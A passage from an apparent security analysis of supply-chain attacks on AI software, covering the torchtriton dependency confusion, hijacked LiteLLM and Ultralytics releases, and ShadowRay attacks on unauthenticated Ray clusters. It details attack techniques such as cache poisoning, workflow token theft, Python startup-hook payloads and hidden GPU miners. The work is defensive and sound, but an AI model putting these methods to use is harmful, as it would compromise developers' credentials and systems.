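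PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December, but Ducklin writes that PyTorch had already replaced it on PyPI with a harmless, empty package at 08:38 that morning. Both accounts can be right only if someone else replaced the package first, and neither explains the gap. Owners of affected machines are better off using PyTorch's longer exposure window.

Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports over 3,000 downloads of the malicious package, compared with about 1.5 million for the main PyTorch package in the same period. The number of victims is hard to estimate from these figures because one person or build machine may download a package many times, and many who installed it may never have imported it. But a single shared build machine can hold credentials for a whole team.

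The case also does not show that any model was affected. The published analyses describe a program that read and sent files, with no function for changing weights. Because of its size limit, it could have taken only the smallest checkpoints, but it could still have taken training scripts, settings and access tokens. A thief could later have used a stolen key to reach a cluster and alter a model there, but none of these accounts covers what happened to the keys after the first theft. The incident is clear evidence of unapproved code (H-1) and exposed secrets (H-3), but provides no evidence either way about altered weights (H-2).

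### The uploader's account

The package's PyPI description said that it was not the real torchtriton and was meant to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities. In a notice on the domain that received the data, the owner promised to delete the data after identifying and telling the vulnerable companies. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* quotes a longer statement in which the uploader apologised, denied wanting anyone's secrets and claimed to have deleted everything. The uploader also claimed to have told Facebook, where PyTorch originated, on 29 December, and to have reported the problem to other affected companies.

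Parts of the uploader's account are plausible. Birsan had done something similar and collected rewards for it, and a thief has little reason to label a package as an impostor. A warning to Facebook might also not have reached the right people, since the Linux Foundation had taken over PyTorch a few months before. But neither TechRadar nor Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports any confirmation from Facebook, and by PyTorch's dates the package had already been available for four days when the uploader claims to have sent the warning.

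The program is better evidence than the statement. The notice mentioned only metadata, such as the machine's name and current directory, but the program also took private keys. The uploader justified the extra collection by saying that such metadata had often failed to identify victims in earlier investigations. A Git configuration, which usually contains a name and an email address, would have helped identify them, but a private key would have added little. TechRadar also reports that the package used known tricks to avoid analysis inside virtual machines, which researchers commonly use to study malware.

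The uploader's intentions remain uncertain, and victims could not safely rely on them. Wiz advised revoking every exposed secret because nobody had verified that the uploader deleted the data. Even if the data was deleted, any copies that others had recorded in transit would remain.

### The unsafe control action

In the table of unsafe control actions above, the incident belongs in the installer's row, under "provided", because the installer installs a release that the project's maintainers did not approve. pip's process model identified packages by name alone, so it treated PyTorch's torchtriton and a stranger's package of the same name as two versions of one package. The documentation comes close to stating this. When several sources offer the chosen version, pip treats any of them as acceptable, "as otherwise the versions would differ". pip had no bug, and nobody had tampered with it.

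A researcher follows PyTorch's instructions to install the nightly build, which requires a package called torchtriton. Both PyTorch's nightly index and PyPI list a package with that name, and PyPI's has the higher version number. The information pip receives from both indexes is accurate, but pip compares the version numbers without checking whether the packages belong to the same project, so it installs the one from PyPI. When the researcher's code imports Triton, the package's binary reads her keys and sends them away.

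When an attacker takes over a genuine package, the file arrives from the right index under the right name, and the installer has nothing to compare. Here, pip knew which index each file came from but did not use that information to choose between them. The missing constraint is therefore easier to meet than the one about maintainers' approval: *the installer must not install a package from an index that neither the user nor the project has accepted as a source for it.* A companion constraint deals with the belief behind the error: *before comparing versions from different indexes, the installer must establish that the name refers to the same project on each.*

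The second controller is PyTorch's release pipeline, which published a build that depended on a package whose name anyone could register. A suitable constraint would be that the pipeline must not publish a build unless the project controls the name of every package it depends on, on every index its users search. PyTorch could have enforced this without any change to pip.

### PyTorch's repair

PyTorch withdrew the nightlies that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered the new name on PyPI with an empty placeholder package. It also asked PyPI's security team for ownership of the old name. Copies of the old builds might still request that name. Users had to uninstall the affected packages and clear pip's cache, since pip could otherwise reinstall a saved copy. These steps could not protect keys that had already been stolen, so Ducklin advised anyone who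 might be affected to generate new ones.

The placeholder works because pip installs the highest version it finds across its indexes. The advisory wrongly said that PyPI takes precedence. If it did, pip would install the empty placeholder and the nightly would lack Triton. Because the placeholder is numbered 0.0.1, pip installs the real package from PyTorch's index instead. The placeholder also prevents anyone else from uploading a higher version to PyPI under the same name.

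The placeholder protects only one package name. Each new dependency that PyTorch hosts itself needs its own placeholder, and somebody has to remember to register it. When a forum user asked whether the release pipeline now checked for such gaps, the person who replied said that placeholders were the common approach, which NVIDIA also used, but did not know of any specific test. The protection also lasts only as long as the account that owns the placeholder remains secure.

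A later PyTorch script for developers goes further and installs an exact version of pytorch-triton from PyTorch's index alone. Triton is now a dependency of stable releases as well as nightlies. Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton* reports that PyTorch 2.7.1, a stable release on PyPI, requires exactly version 3.3.1 of a package called triton. A similar mistake today could therefore reach far more people.

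### Changing how installers choose

Placeholders do not change pip's rule. Python's developers discuss such changes in Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), which the community debates and then accepts or rejects. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a direct response to the PyTorch incident, attributes it to the way installers merge the contents of separate indexes into one list, even though packages with the same name on different indexes may be unrelated.

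Under the proposal, an installer that finds a name on more than one remote index would stop with an error unless it had evidence that the entries belonged together. An index operator could provide this evidence by declaring that its copy of a project "tracks" the original elsewhere, as a mirror does. Alternatively, a project's owner could list every index where the project is published, and the installer would accept the list only if all of those indexes gave the same one. An impostor on PyPI could list PyTorch's index as another location for the project, but PyTorch's index would not list PyPI in return, so the installer would stop.

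If the installer refuses to proceed, a stranger who registers a package name can no longer get code onto PyTorch users' machines but can still stop their installations from working. Stufft acknowledges this and recommends that installers also let users specify which index a given package should come from. He rejects relying on such settings alone because the people who most need protection are the least likely to configure them.

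In the *PEP 708* discussion on the Python forum, the reviewer accepted the proposal only provisionally because it specifies what indexes publish but does not require any installer to use that data. Final acceptance requires working support in PyPI, at least one other index and pip. PyPI has supported the proposal since 2024, according to a later post in the same discussion. Progress on pip support has been slow, as a volunteer working on it said in the discussion of *PEP 759, External Wheel Hosting*. Other indexes gain little by publishing the data until pip reads it, and the feature is of little use to pip's users while few indexes publish the data. The proposal's page, last updated in February 2025, lists it as provisional, and pip's documentation in 2026 still describes the old rule.

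*PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024) calls pip's rule "version priority" and contrasts it with "index priority", the default in the newer installer uv. With index priority, the installer searches indexes in order and moves to the next only if the current one has no suitable candidate. A higher version number on PyPI makes no difference if PyTorch's index comes first and has a suitable torchtriton.

Stufft had rejected ordering because pip's developers had spent more than 15 years teaching users that index order doesn't matter, and because a wrong order fails silently. Index priority can also miss a newer release on a later index. If the first index is temporarily unreachable, an installer that moves on to the next one will be exposed again, so Sarahan recommends that it stop with an error. PEP 766, still a draft in August 2026, is only informational. Participants in its discussion pointed out that it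 sets shared terms but doesn't require installers to change their behavior, and called for a separate standard that would require this.

In *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, Brabban tested the current behaviour with two harmless packages of the same name. Version 0.0.1 on a private index represented the genuine package, and version 1.0.0 on PyPI represented the impostor.

| Installer and setting | Package installed |
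|---|---|
| pip, with no index specified | Impostor |
| pip, with the private index as an extra index | Impostor |
| pip, with the private index as the only index | Genuine |
| uv, with the private index as an extra index | Genuine |
| uv, set to take the best version from any index | Impostor |

A team that uses only a private index can still install public software. The private index in the test, hosted by GitLab, forwarded requests for packages it lacked to PyPI, so one command installed both the genuine test package and a well-known public library. Pipenv, another installer, now ties each package to a named index. According to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*, its developers deprecated unrestricted searching across several indexes for security reasons.

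In the first row of the table, the user has forgotten to name the private index, so pip goes to PyPI, where the only package with that name is the impostor. Because the installer checks only one index, there is no confusion between indexes for index priority or PEP 708 to resolve. A placeholder on PyPI would help, because the owner would already hold the name.

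## Hijacked releases of AI packages, 2024 to 2026

To publish a malicious version of a package that people already use, an attacker has to take over something its maintainers control, such as an account, an upload token or the release pipeline. By contrast, the person who uploaded torchtriton in 2022 needed only an unregistered name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble a popular one.

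Between December 2024 and November 2026, attackers hijacked at least five packages that AI developers install: Ultralytics, for computer vision; LiteLLM, for calling language models; PyTorch Lightning, for organising PyTorch training runs; mistralai, Mistral AI's client library; and Microsoft's Agent Framework, for building AI agents. They hijacked LiteLLM twice.

### Ultralytics and the leftover token

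Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics on PyPI. The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which can save time by reusing files cached by earlier runs. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker tampered with the cache that the release build used. The published package therefore differed from the source code, and reviewing the source would not have revealed the problem. In the earlier table of unsafe control actions, this is the release pipeline's entry under "provided".

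The attacker then published more versions without using the pipeline. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a pipeline a short-lived token for each release. But the pipeline could still read an older, long-lived upload token that nobody had revoked, possibly left over from before the change.

Provenance attestations, which are signed records of a package's origin and build, helped investigators tell the two rounds apart. The first releases had attestations naming the project's own workflow, so investigators knew to look for the malicious code in the source or the build. The later releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. Installers could also have detected the missing attestations, but they did not yet use attestations.

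The payload was XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours and that the number of victims might be substantial. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the warnings came from users. One found that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub, and another saw a processor running at 100%. A miner is easy to notice because it has to use the processor. The attackers of 2026 wanted credentials, which a program can steal by copying a few files and exiting, and that is much harder to notice.

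### A security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM is a library and proxy server that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. A company that runs the proxy usually stores the keys for all its model providers in the proxy's database, so an attacker who gets into the server gets every key.

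Before releasing a version, LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. STPA treats the scanner as a source of feedback, since its findings help the maintainers decide whether to publish a build, and an analyst would normally ask what happens if that feedback is wrong or missing. In March 2026 the scanner's access mattered rather than its findings. Trivy ran inside the pipeline and could read its secrets, including the credential for publishing LiteLLM.

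According to Akamai (2026), the criminal group TeamPCP had taken over Trivy through a misconfigured trigger, `pull_request_target`, in one of Trivy's GitHub workflows. The trigger starts a project's automation when an outsider proposes a change, and gives it access to the project's secrets. If the workflow also runs the outsider's code, the outsider can read those secrets. The attackers stole an access token this way and used it about three weeks later, on 19 March. Datadog Security Labs describes the campaign passing through Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and another security company, Checkmarx, before it reached PyPI.

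A compromised copy of Trivy exposed LiteLLM's upload token, and on 24 March the attackers used the token to publish versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. They did not need to change LiteLLM's source repository or run its release process. The attack involved two unsafe actions. LiteLLM's pipeline ran a version of the Trivy scanner that its maintainers had not approved [H-1, H-3], and users' installers then installed a LiteLLM release that LiteLLM's maintainers had not approved [H-1, H-3].

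Three days later the group published malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone-services library. These versions stayed online for 3 hours 42 minutes. According to PyPI's staff, attackers use keys from one package's users to take over other packages, and repeat the cycle as long as it yields new keys.

### How long the March releases were online

Accounts of how long the hijacked LiteLLM releases were available in March range from about 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined the releases, which blocked people from installing them. It also warns anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00. LiteLLM's staff and PyPI finished deleting the files at 16:00, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

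PyPI's staff measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes and the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes later, which matches the total allowing for rounding. Their figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine and keeps the upload records. Two other pieces of evidence count against the 40-minute figure.

The bad versions of LiteLLM were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI's staff put the package's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, so there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every installation had taken a bad version.

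According to Integrity360, researchers at the company FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload. One of them, Callum McMahon, confirmed it with a fresh download from PyPI (Willison, 2026), so the file was still available then.

The download figures also give a rare measure of how often people let the installer choose the version. At the normal rate, LiteLLM would have been installed about 258,000 times in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 downloads are 46% of that. PyPI's staff conclude that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installations took whatever version was newest. This assumes that traffic was normal that morning, and it counts installations rather than people.

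The malware in 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until the machine crashed. Trend Micro calls this an accidental fork bomb, a program that exhausts a computer by endlessly copying itself. Without this bug, the malware would probably have been reported later.

The attackers then tried to interfere with the warnings. According to Integrity360, at 12:44 they used a network of automated accounts to flood the GitHub issue about the malware with spam, and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". Users checking whether LiteLLM was safe would have seen a closed issue. PyPI still received 13 reports through its own reporting feature, where the attackers could not close them.

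### Python startup hooks

The two March versions ran their malicious code differently. In 1.82.7 it was in a proxy server file, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also included `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts, normally to find extra folders to search for packages, but it also executes any line in them that begins with an import command. A package that installs such a file can therefore run code in every later Python process in the same environment.

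The October release used the same technique. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a `.pth` file that stole credentials and a `sitecustomize.py` file that installed a back door. Python also loads `sitecustomize.py` automatically at startup, so that administrators can adjust local settings.

The torchtriton malware ran only when a program imported it, but startup hooks can run malware without an import. If a researcher installs an agent framework that depends on a compromised release of LiteLLM, then starts an unrelated training run in the same environment, the malware starts before the first line of her script. It can read everything the run can read, and it could also replace the training framework's functions in memory before training begins. The published analyses of the LiteLLM malware describe theft and remote control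 but not changes to training, although a back door that runs new code on request could have added them later.

According to Trend Micro, the March payload first collected credentials, then tried to spread through Kubernetes, which many organisations use to run software across a cluster, and finally installed a lasting back door. Willison's longer list of what it collected includes database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the October version also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database. On cloud machines it also requested the credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine.

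Startup hooks also complicate the repair. A post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), tells affected users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version, rather than rely on the new version to overwrite them. The earlier table lists leaving those files in place under "stopped too soon" for the installer.

### After March

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that more than 2,500 organisations "may have been potentially affected" by the attack and put the number of exposed software pipelines at 434,000. Another company, Hudson Rock, released a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* lists Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services, Deutsche Bahn and the London Stock Exchange Group among the organisations. It also reports that independent researcher Kevin Beaumont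 found some stolen keys still valid almost five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. One download can reach many pipelines through a cached copy or a shared machine image, and the archive may include data stolen through other packages in the campaign. The figure is better read as the number of pipelines in the archive than as the number compromised through LiteLLM.

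On 30 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning. Lightning runs the loop that feeds data to the model and applies each update, so malicious code in it runs in the same process as the model's weights. On 11 May, a campaign that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud hit more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai 2.4.6. The malicious code in mistralai ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM told its users that it was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web without that library. In November, attackers published malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework. Agent frameworks commonly hold keys for both models and the tools their agents use.

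LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process after the March attack. They moved security scans and tests into isolated environments, put the release steps in a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing their Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). An attacker could no longer publish a release with a token stolen from the scanner's environment. Less than seven months later, the rebuilt pipeline published malware.

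### The October attack, step by step

Jensen and Wang (2026) give LiteLLM's own account of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to the company's Agent Platform was committed to a public repository. The platform was an experimental system in which AI agents wrote changes to LiteLLM's code and proposed them on GitHub. The team soon noticed the mistake, replaced the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but did not revoke the master key.

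The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and its builders had given it an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. That evening the attacker created temporary branches in LiteLLM's repositories and ran workflows that sent out any secrets the pipelines could read, including tokens belonging to two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places these runs between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and reports that the attacker deleted the run records minutes later.

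On 21 October the attacker tried to change the source address in the repository that controls releases from `BerriAI/litellm` to the lookalike `Berri-AI/litellm`. The repository's tight restrictions on approvals blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and then made the change.

Publishing normally required an authorised engineer to start the release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The pipeline fetched the code from the lookalike repository, then built, signed and published it.

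| Time (UTC), 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and changes the source address |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
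| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The hijacked LiteLLM package was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the Docker images were available for 2 hours 34 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz considers this typical of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. The attacker had also searched LiteLLM's own systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

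### The unsafe control actions of October

Three unsafe control actions account for most of the damage. As before, H-1 is unapproved code and H-3 is exposed secrets.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Feedback that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | LiteLLM's staff do not revoke the Agent Platform's master key after it has appeared in a public repository [H-1, H-3] | A test showing that the old key still worked |
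| Provided | The release pipeline publishes a build whose source is a repository outside the project [H-1, H-3] | A check of the source address against a record that the pipeline's users cannot edit |
| Too late | PyPI quarantines the release after tens of thousands of downloads [H-1, H-3] | An alarm, before publication, that someone had switched off the protections |

**Revocation.** Replacing a public commit does not withdraw the key in it, since anyone who copied the file still has it. LiteLLM's staff knew this, because they listed the keys for revocation, but the work stopped before the master key. Their records evidently did not alert them that one key remained. The organisation that told Beaumont it had replaced its keys had the same problem, and in both cases someone could have found it by trying the old key. A suitable constraint is: *after a key has been exposed, somebody must confirm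 that every system rejects it.*

In the publication, the pipeline did what its settings required. Its process model included an address for the source code, and the attacker had changed the address. The signature on the result was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had built the package. An earlier constraint in this analysis asked for evidence of approval that a thief with only the project's publishing credential could not produce. The October release would have satisfied it, because this thief controlled the pipeline as well. The constraint needs to go further: *the evidence of approval must come from something that nobody can alter by taking control of the release pipeline.*

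PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes after the researcher's report. The delay did harm, but a faster quarantine would not have helped people who had already installed the package. The attacker had begun overriding the repository's protections 91 minutes before publication, a little after 3 a.m. in California. Jensen and Wang describe that route as noisy, but nobody acted on this earlier warning. They add that the Docker images took longer to remove because colleagues had to wake the people with access to that registry.

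### Two accounts and one attacker

LiteLLM's relaxed rule depended on two engineers agreeing to a release, but the pipeline could check only that the commands came from two accounts. Anyone who copies an account's token can act as that account. The pipeline's process model therefore treated the two commands as agreement from two people, when one attacker had sent both.

Requiring two approvals helps when an attacker has to steal each token separately. Here the attacker stole both from the same organisation's pipelines, within minutes and by the same method, so the second approval added almost no work. It even helped the attacker, who could spread actions across several identities so that each proposal and approval looked like ordinary teamwork. Jensen and Wang think this is why the attacker used the engineers' tokens when the owner's token alone would have been enough.

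Two-factor authentication relied on a similar assumption. The owner had proved their identity with a second factor when the token was issued, possibly months earlier. GitHub normally asks for the second factor again before certain sensitive actions, but it exempts this type of token. The original check did not show who was using the token in October.

The office device in LiteLLM's normal rule was better protection, because a remote attacker cannot copy a physical object. A corresponding constraint would bar the pipeline from publishing unless two people had approved the release, at least one of them by a means that a copied token cannot imitate. Even then, the two people would need to know what they were approving, because an honest engineer asked to approve a routine release might not notice one extra hyphen in the source address.

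LiteLLM stated in its first incident notice that the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". The later account shows that most of these controls depended on the owner's token. With it, the attacker could steal the engineers' tokens, switch off the repository's protections and, if necessary, change the approval rule. LiteLLM had given this token to an experimental tool whose master key was public, which placed the tool at the top of the control structure, above the release pipeline and everyone who approves releases.

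### Controls that wear down under pressure to ship

Between March and October, LiteLLM's maintainers showed the kind of organisational drift that Young and Leveson meant STPA-Sec to find, even though they had good reason to be careful. In the spring they separated the release steps from the rest of their work and invited outsiders to audit the software. In the third week of October they temporarily loosened the approval rule so that they could publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions.

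Their reasons were sensible. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 on 24 March to 1.107 on 21 October, about one minor version every eight days, and a rule that ties each release to one device in one office slows that pace. Delayed fixes also harm customers. In September, a memory fault in version 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one customer's servers. LiteLLM had merged the fix on 3 September, two days before marking that version as stable, but had not included it.

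A release rule has a visible cost each time it delays a fix, while the attack that it prevents leaves no trace. A team that judges its rules by what it can observe will tend to relax them, and each quiet week will appear to confirm that this was safe. The rule about the office device was therefore itself under the control of people who received feedback mainly about its inconvenience. Analysts can include this in the control structure by treating a change to a release rule as a control action in its own right. The constraint might be: *nobody may weaken a release control without meeting the control's own requirements, and any exception must end automatically.*

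This constraint alone probably would not have stopped the October release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the approval rule without LiteLLM's help. Doing so would have added an entry to the audit log, but the attacker had already left conspicuous entries by overriding the repository's protections, and nobody responded in time. The loosened rule made the attack quieter, but the unrevoked key and the owner's token in an experimental tool made it possible. Both were also cases of work left unfinished or never limited.

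Afterwards, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could be sure of, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its image-signing key and, from mid-November, signed its releases without a stored key.

### What the published accounts leave out

Most of what is known about these attacks comes from the hijacked projects and from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Neely (2026) makes this point about the October release in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. The two-hour window is the maintainers' own figure, a security vendor supplied the detailed analysis, and nobody knows how many systems installed the release.

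In March, LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes was barely a quarter of the time that PyPI measured, and someone who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that an installation at noon was safe. The error may not have been deliberate, since the company published its statement during the investigation. Its account of the October attack also changed. LiteLLM initially believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet, and did not identify the master key until 23 October. A team that had used the first account to decide what to check in its own systems would have looked in the wrong place.

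Security companies benefit from reporting large numbers, and others tend to drop their qualifiers when repeating the claims. TechRadar, for example, omits CloudSEK's "potentially" in its summary and states that credentials were harvested from more than 2,500 organisations.

Downstream victims rarely identify themselves. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to version 1.107.0, although it had been downloaded 49,000 times and Wiz had observed the use of stolen Amazon credentials. The names from the March attack became public because researchers obtained the stolen files. The list shows whose credentials were exposed, but not what anyone did with them. The most important question for AI developers, whether anyone used a stolen key to reach weights, training data or a cluster, remains unanswered.

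## Attacks on exposed schedulers, notebooks and gateways

Some training clusters accept jobs from anyone who can reach them over the network, so an attacker can run code there without a stolen key or a hijacked package. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using such clusters, which ran the job scheduler Ray, since September 2023. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. Ray keeps a history of the jobs it has run, so the researchers could read many of the attackers' commands, which is rarely possible with hijacked packages.

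### A job interface without authentication

A Ray cluster has one head machine and any number of workers. The head machine serves the dashboard, a web page that shows the state of the cluster, and accepts jobs, which are little more than commands to run, through the same port. When a researcher submits a training script, her computer sends the head machine a web request containing the command that starts the script. Ray runs the command and keeps the output for her to read on the dashboard.

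Until November 2025, open-source Ray did not authenticate requests. Anyone who could open the dashboard could submit a job that ran any command, because Ray exists to run the code it receives. Ray's official guidance, *Security*, warns that the software does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder. It makes developers and the people who provide their machines responsible for keeping strangers out.

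Oligo found that ready-made templates for deploying Ray often set its dashboard to listen on every network address of the machine, and that the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged the same setting. If the machine was reachable from the internet, this setting exposed the job interface too. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not known that the dashboard accepted jobs.

### What the first campaign took

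Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. The oldest trace, from 5 September 2023, was a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The US government's vulnerability database published the flaw twelve weeks later. The first cryptocurrency miner the researchers noticed dated from February 2024.

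The job histories in the report show attackers repeatedly reading the file that holds a machine's password hashes, and installing cryptocurrency miners. The researchers also found many other secrets on machines that attackers had controlled, including passwords for production databases, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Some tokens for Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, allowed the holder to overwrite existing models. The attackers had enough access to copy all these secrets, but the report does not show that they copied each one.

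Oligo also warns that attackers could have altered models during training, but describes no case in which they did. ShadowRay is therefore strong evidence of unapproved code (H-1) and exposed secrets (H-3), but it shows only that attackers had the opportunity to alter weights (H-2).

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised in the campaign were worth almost a billion dollars. *Towards Secure MLOps* misreports this, stating that attackers exfiltrated "more than $1 billion worth of data". Oligo's estimate covers hardware, most of which its owners presumably still have, and does not include the value of any data. Oligo does not explain its calculation, but gives $858,480 as the highest annual rent for a machine with graphics processors on Amazon's cloud. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Nobody has published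 a total for the victims' losses.

### The second campaign

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that different attackers were using the same interface on a larger scale. Once inside a cluster, these attackers asked Ray for a list of its machines and submitted a job pinned to each one. As with the forged commands described earlier, the workers received an ordinary instruction from their own scheduler.

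The attackers also tried to hide the miner from administrators. They limited their use of the processors to about 60%, gave the miner the name of a routine system process, and concealed its work on the graphics processors. On one cluster it occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% utilisation. The attackers also read Ray's error messages from failed jobs and corrected the next attempt. Leftover comments in their code suggest that a language model wrote much of it.

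Compromised machines checked a repository on the code-hosting site GitLab for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November. The attackers were working from GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. They also used captured clusters to search for more clusters. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole database passwords. They also found models that the attackers could have taken, but do not report that any were.

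### Counting exposed servers

In March 2024 Oligo described thousands of Ray servers reachable from the internet. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, put the number at more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another. They describe the growth both as tenfold and as starting from a few thousand. These cannot both be right, because tenfold growth to 200,000 would have started from about 20,000. The number has clearly risen a great deal, but the rate is uncertain.

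The 230,000 figure counts servers that responded to a scan, not confirmed victims. Some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. A scan also can't establish whether a cluster belongs to a laboratory or a student, or what its jobs can access.

Scans also miss clusters. A cluster rented for an afternoon may run entirely between scans, and a scan from outside can't see one on a company's internal network, even if every employee can submit jobs to it. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw attackers changing firewall rules to keep rival criminals out of captured machines, and those rules could block scanners too.

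After the first campaign, Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, released a tool that owners could use to test whether their cluster's ports accepted connections from outside. Anyscale warned that the tool could wrongly report no open ports if a firewall sent traffic to Ray through a different port number. The tool also did not test whether a port asked for a login, so an alarm did not prove that the cluster was open to strangers.

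### The dispute over Ray's design

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in 2023. Anyscale fixed four, which were ordinary mistakes, but declined to treat the fifth, missing authentication, as a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray is useful because it runs arbitrary code for its users, so its security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. Anyone inside that boundary can already run code, so a bug that gives them another way to do it adds no new ability. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

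Oligo replied that users could not be relied on to supply the boundary. Many people who run Ray know machine learning but little about security, and the project's own guides had steered some of them towards the risky setting. The dispute also made exposed clusters harder to detect. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label "Disputed", as does the entry for pip's extra-index option. Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a security team could scan its cluster regularly without learning that it was open.

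Both sides accept that the scheduler must not run a job unless something has established that the requester may use the cluster. For a hazard analysis, this rule matters more than whether the missing login is a bug. The rule does not specify who must enforce it, and Anyscale gave that duty to the operators of each cluster. Operators could enforce it by closing a port, but they lacked feedback that a cluster was exposed, because an exposed cluster runs its owner's jobs exactly as a private one does.

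Anyscale was also a controller, and it also lacked feedback. It directed users through documentation and default settings, but it could not learn from these whether users followed its instructions. Oligo's report provided that information in March 2024. Anyscale responded by releasing a port-checking tool, which helped operators who knew they had something to check. These were probably not the operators most at risk.

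Default settings affect even operators who don't read the documentation. On 21 November 2025, three days after the second Oligo report and almost two years after the promise, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that Ray could now require a token, a secret string shared by the cluster and its users. The announcement called the feature "opt-out", but in version 2.52.0 operators had to switch it on. According to the security company Miggo, that default received its own vulnerability number.

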